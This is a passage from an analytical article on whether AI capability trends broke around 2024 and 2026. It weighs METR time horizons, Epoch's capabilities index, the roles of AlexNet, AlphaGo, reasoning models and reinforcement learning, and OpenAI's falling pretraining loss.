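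METR's horizons support only part of this account. Anthropic's best horizon doubled about every 3.7 months between Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at almost the same rate from then until Claude Opus 4.5. By this measure, Anthropic's models were already improving quickly in 2024. But the first period includes most of the flat stretch, so the horizons may exaggerate Anthropic's early progress.

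The largest change reported in 2026 is in a different quantity, log-perplexity, which measures a model's error in predicting unseen text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that it fell by about 0.022 a year for OpenAI's models until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The ECI did not break its trend, and neither did the MCI, a capability measure from METR's November update. According to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively explained the mismatch on 5 December by suggesting that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Perplexity is measured before a model writes out any reasoning, so a model could predict text much better and still gain less from a long chain of reasoning.

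Future horizons may be harder to interpret even if METR can measure them. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, but they can split a month-long project into smaller pieces. If agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could also split up longer projects, they might make progress on projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching improvement in the underlying model. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

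## Whether AlexNet, AlphaGo and reasoning models caused the breaks

People often explain a trend break by naming a famous system that came out around the same time. They credit AlexNet with the fast growth in training compute after 2010, AlphaGo with the very large models after 2015, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, with the speed-up in 2024. A nearby date is weak evidence that a system caused the break. The system also has to have come out early enough for developers to react and train new models, and some mechanism has to link it to the quantity on the chart. If it did cause the break, the trend should change only for the models it affected.

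A lasting change in slope also needs a cause that keeps acting. If every developer switches once to a chip that is ten times faster, compute jumps tenfold and then grows at its old rate.

### Picking the event after seeing the plot

AI has so many well-known releases that almost any date is close to one. Suppose ten famous systems come out at random times over five years. The chance that at least one falls within three months of a given date is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The chance that at least one falls within six months is 89%.

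Uncertainty about the break date gives an analyst even more choice. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 2024 break in its capabilities index runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all came out during those 17 months. GPT-4 came out three days before the interval, and o1-preview 24 days after it. Someone who already believed any of these models was a turning point could cite the same fit as support.

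### AlexNet

Sevilla and colleagues' compute data are about as consistent with fast growth starting in 2010 as in 2012, so they can't show whether AlexNet came before that growth or two years into it. Researchers were already training neural networks on graphics chips in 2006, which is evidence for an earlier start. In speech recognition, the leading labs accepted deep networks independently of AlexNet.

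AlexNet was also not a large jump in compute. In OpenAI's 2018 list, it used about 2.8 times as much as a network from July 2012, and a network from November 2013 used only 7% more than AlexNet. The big increase came in September 2014, when two systems used roughly 16 to 20 times as much as AlexNet.

A two-year delay makes sense if AlexNet worked mainly as publicity, because companies had to notice the result, hire people and buy hardware before they could train anything much larger. Training on two graphics chips instead of ordinary processors was a one-time gain. The later growth required more chips every year, and AlexNet gave companies a reason to pay for them.

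However, cheaper chips and better software could have produced the same delay. If AlexNet was the main cause, growth in training compute should have sped up in image recognition before it did in language or games, but the database has too few systems from before 2012 to check this. AlexNet probably spread a change that had already begun, and may have sped it up.

### AlphaGo and Google's budget

AlphaGo is a doubtful cause of the large-scale group because it was one of the group's first members. DeepMind's program beat a professional Go player in private in October 2015. The public learned of this in January 2016, and the match against Lee Sedol took place that March. Other developers could hardly have reacted to AlphaGo in late 2015, when the group is supposed to begin.

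Which companies owned the systems is a better clue. In December 2015, the two newest results in OpenAI's list came from Microsoft and Baidu, and each used 0.3 petaflop/s-days or less. The next three, from late 2016, used between 5 and 79 petaflop/s-days, and all came from Google, which shared a parent company with DeepMind. The figure of 79 is for Google's translation system and includes a 32-fold adjustment by OpenAI. Even without the adjustment, that system used about eight times as much compute as Baidu's.

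A translation system and an image classifier have little in common with a Go program except access to Google's money and chips, so corporate budgets explain the group better than AlphaGo does. But this evidence comes from only five systems, on a list that favours large training runs. A proper test would compare what the same companies spent on training before and after 2015, but nobody has published those figures.

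There may also be less to explain than in 2022, because Epoch AI's larger database no longer supports a separate era of large models. A proposed cause only has to explain a burst of unusually large training runs, most of them from one corporate group.

### Whether o1-preview came too late

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, about five months after most estimates of the break. Reasoning models could still have caused it, because those estimates usually come from fitting two lines that have to meet, which can date a sudden jump in September too early. But other models that came out before o1-preview, or that didn't write out long reasoning, had also begun to improve quickly.

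GPT-4.5 is the clearest example of fast progress by a model that wasn't a reasoning model. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as a larger model that did not write out long reasoning before answering. Its time horizon was between 30 and 40 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for GPT-4o nine and a half months earlier. The horizon therefore doubled every 4.5 to 5.6 months, much closer to the fast trend than to the old doubling time of seven months. However, GPT-4.5 may have learned from text that reasoning models wrote, so they may have contributed to its result.

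Part of the apparent speed-up in spring 2024 may also come from an unusually slow year before it. According to SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. If developers used their improvements to cut costs, the capability record would stay flat and then rise steeply once they returned to building stronger models. A two-line fit would place the break at the end of the flat period, whatever caused the growth afterwards.

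A new method may also be in use well before its release date. SemiAnalysis notes that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on spending more computation per answer, so companies could have used early versions of the technique before OpenAI sold a product based on it. This makes the reasoning explanation more plausible but harder to refute, because when the internal start date is unknown, one can assume a date that fits any break.

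The breaks came at different times at different companies, which gives a somewhat better test. nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both breaks. On this view, coding agents are not needed to explain Anthropic's speed-up. They were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

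But Anthropic's first model with a long-reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, well before the company's supposed break. The explanation works only if Anthropic began reasoning training on a small scale and expanded it months later. Internal records of its reinforcement-learning compute could confirm this. Without them, the only evidence for when the expansion happened is the scores it is meant to explain.

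### Reinforcement learning and better data

The strongest evidence for a change after initial training comes from two OpenAI models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which was released 11 months later. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. But o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-4o scored 127.

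A gain of 22 points would have taken more than two and a half years at the rate of 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI found before April 2024. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Better initial training is an unlikely explanation because the two models were about equally good at predicting text. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the longer answers it taught o3 to write.

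OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train InstructGPT in 2022, two years too early to explain the break, and that method mostly made models more helpful and obedient. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, is a better candidate because it gives a model direct practice at the kinds of tasks in METR's suite. Some forum commenters suspected that Anthropic had already used it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software work for a model from June 2024.

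Better training data is another possibility. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data collections and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

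Together that is a 44-fold saving in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is a large contribution to progress, but a six-year total doesn't show that data improved faster around 2024. The largest training run in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, about half a millionth of GPT-4's compute, and the experiment covered only initial training. Carefully chosen examples for reinforcement learning could have had a different effect.

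Among open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, initial training and later improvements both seem to matter. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models to two variables:

ECI = a + b × pretraining loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, which measures how much newer models gain at the same pretraining loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so changes that did not lower the loss accounted for about half of their progress.

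The other half, 6.4 points a year, is close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without long reasoning. This would fit a simple explanation: gains from initial training continued at their old pace, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled the total gain. The match could be a coincidence, though. All 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, so the study has no data from before the break, and OpenAI's models followed a different path.

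### More computation per answer

Reasoning models also cost more to run, because they write thousands of extra words before answering. If horizons had grown mainly because developers spent more and more on each task, the faster trend would end when the cost became too high. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation. A reader of the post suggested testing it by comparing how quickly the cost of running models doubles with how quickly the horizon doubles.

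The price of running the newest models on benchmarks has risen 3× to 18× a year, doubling every 2.9 to 7.6 months. A four-month doubling of the horizon is 8× a year, which falls inside that range, so the check doesn't settle the matter on these figures.

An invented example shows why the comparison is useful. Suppose a model spends $5 on a one-hour task that a person would do for $100. A year later, the horizon has grown to eight hours:

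| Growth in cost per task | Cost to the model | Cost to a person | Model's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| 3× | $15 | $800 | 2% |
| 8× | $40 | $800 | 5% |
| 18× | $90 | $800 | 11% |

Higher spending is easy to sustain if the value of the work grows just as fast. Only the case in the last row is a problem, and even then the model would stay cheaper than a person for several more years at the same rates.

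The effect of extra computation also depends partly on training. An older model prompted to write ten times as much would gain little if it could not detect and correct its own errors.

Models that don't write out their reasoning have continued to improve, but more slowly than reasoning models. By Epoch AI's rough conversion between its index and METR's time horizons, their progress is equivalent to the horizon doubling about every ten months, compared with every 4.3 months for reasoning models. The ten-month figure is an average over one year of almost no progress and one year of fast progress.

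### A one-time gain or faster growth

Even if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, growth might not stay fast. Developers initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that amount quickly without buying many more chips. Once it matched the compute used for initial training, it could grow only as fast as the total compute budget. In a 2025 forum discussion, one commenter argued that this catch-up would bring the old trend forward by less than a year and then end.

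The opposing view is that reinforcement learning gave developers a second way to turn compute into ability, so growth should stay faster even after the catch-up. Both views can be partly right. Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of each kind of compute, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a quarter as much as a tenfold increase in initial training:

| Phase | Initial training compute | Reinforcement-learning compute | Growth in ability |
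|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5× a year | Negligible | Old rate |
| During the catch-up | 5× a year | 1,000× a year | 2.1 times the old rate |
| After it | 5× a year | 5× a year | 1.25 times the old rate |

The 1,000× figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold growth every four months. In this example, most of the speed-up is temporary, but growth stays above its old rate.

METR's data give a rough estimate of the gain. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's task horizon was 2.3 doublings ahead of a trend that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubles every seven months. That lead equals 16 months of growth at the old rate, which is more than the commenter allowed for, and it excludes any gain from before February 2025. If the newer task suite gives horizons that are 2.3 times too long, the lead shrinks to about eight months.

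The speed-up has also lasted longer than it should have if reinforcement learning were only catching up with initial training. Epoch AI's figures imply that catching up would have taken about eight months, but horizons were still growing quickly in late 2026, two years after o1-preview. Reinforcement learning may have started from a smaller share or grown more slowly than those figures imply. Another improvement may also have taken over when the first gain ran out, as OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest.

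### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

The figures come from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most methods in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and proposed tracking progress by how well models do it. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text the model hasn't seen, one takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and then:

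log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability)

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code and measured their loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At the rates METR fitted, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break in February 2026 and 17% a year after it. Seven months at the new rate lowered the loss as much as the previous four years had.

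The speed-up of about seven times is less certain than it looks from the fit. Techkoll reports that METR found speed-ups from four to ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also had few models to fit, and they left out OpenAI's newest internal model.

Some of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. That change came two years before the 2026 break, so it could more easily have distorted the early part of the curve than created the break. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, but this is a smaller concern because Ivanov found that scores on code,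 web pages and other text gave much the same results for open-weight models.

Reinforcement learning can't have lowered the loss directly because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the measure describes a model before that stage of training begins. The direct causes must be larger training runs, better data or better methods for initial training. Reasoning models could still have helped indirectly, by writing training text or assisting researchers.

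The older part of the curve is evidence about the cause of the 2024 break. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although it was lower for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's capability scores rose faster during this period. Better text prediction therefore can't explain the speed-up, at least at OpenAI, and the most likely cause is changes made after initial training. OpenAI could still have made advances in initial training and used them to make models of the same quality more cheaply.

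In 2026 the pattern reversed. Loss fell much faster, but the capability index had no matching break. If METR's tentative explanation is right, OpenAI's models differ in how much of their ability comes from predicting text and how much from using long answers well. Capability could then have grown steadily even as the causes changed, with reinforcement learning providing most of the gains until 2025 and initial training providing more of them in 2026.

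The new rate may not last either. gw thinks OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up initial training, and points to Greg Brockman's statement that Spud, a model from about March 2026, brought together two years of research. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for several larger, partly overlapping training runs.

The catch-up account fits the size of the change. From 2022 to the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. A developer that had improved steadily at that rate would have reached the same loss without any break. OpenAI's loss should soon start to fall more slowly if it was only catching up, but the faster decline should continue if better research methods or help from AI systems caused it.

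Anthropic did not have the same long pause, so its models provide a comparison. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. This supports the view that OpenAI's sharp break was partly catch-up, though there may also have been a smaller speed-up at both companies. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better use of the same compute.
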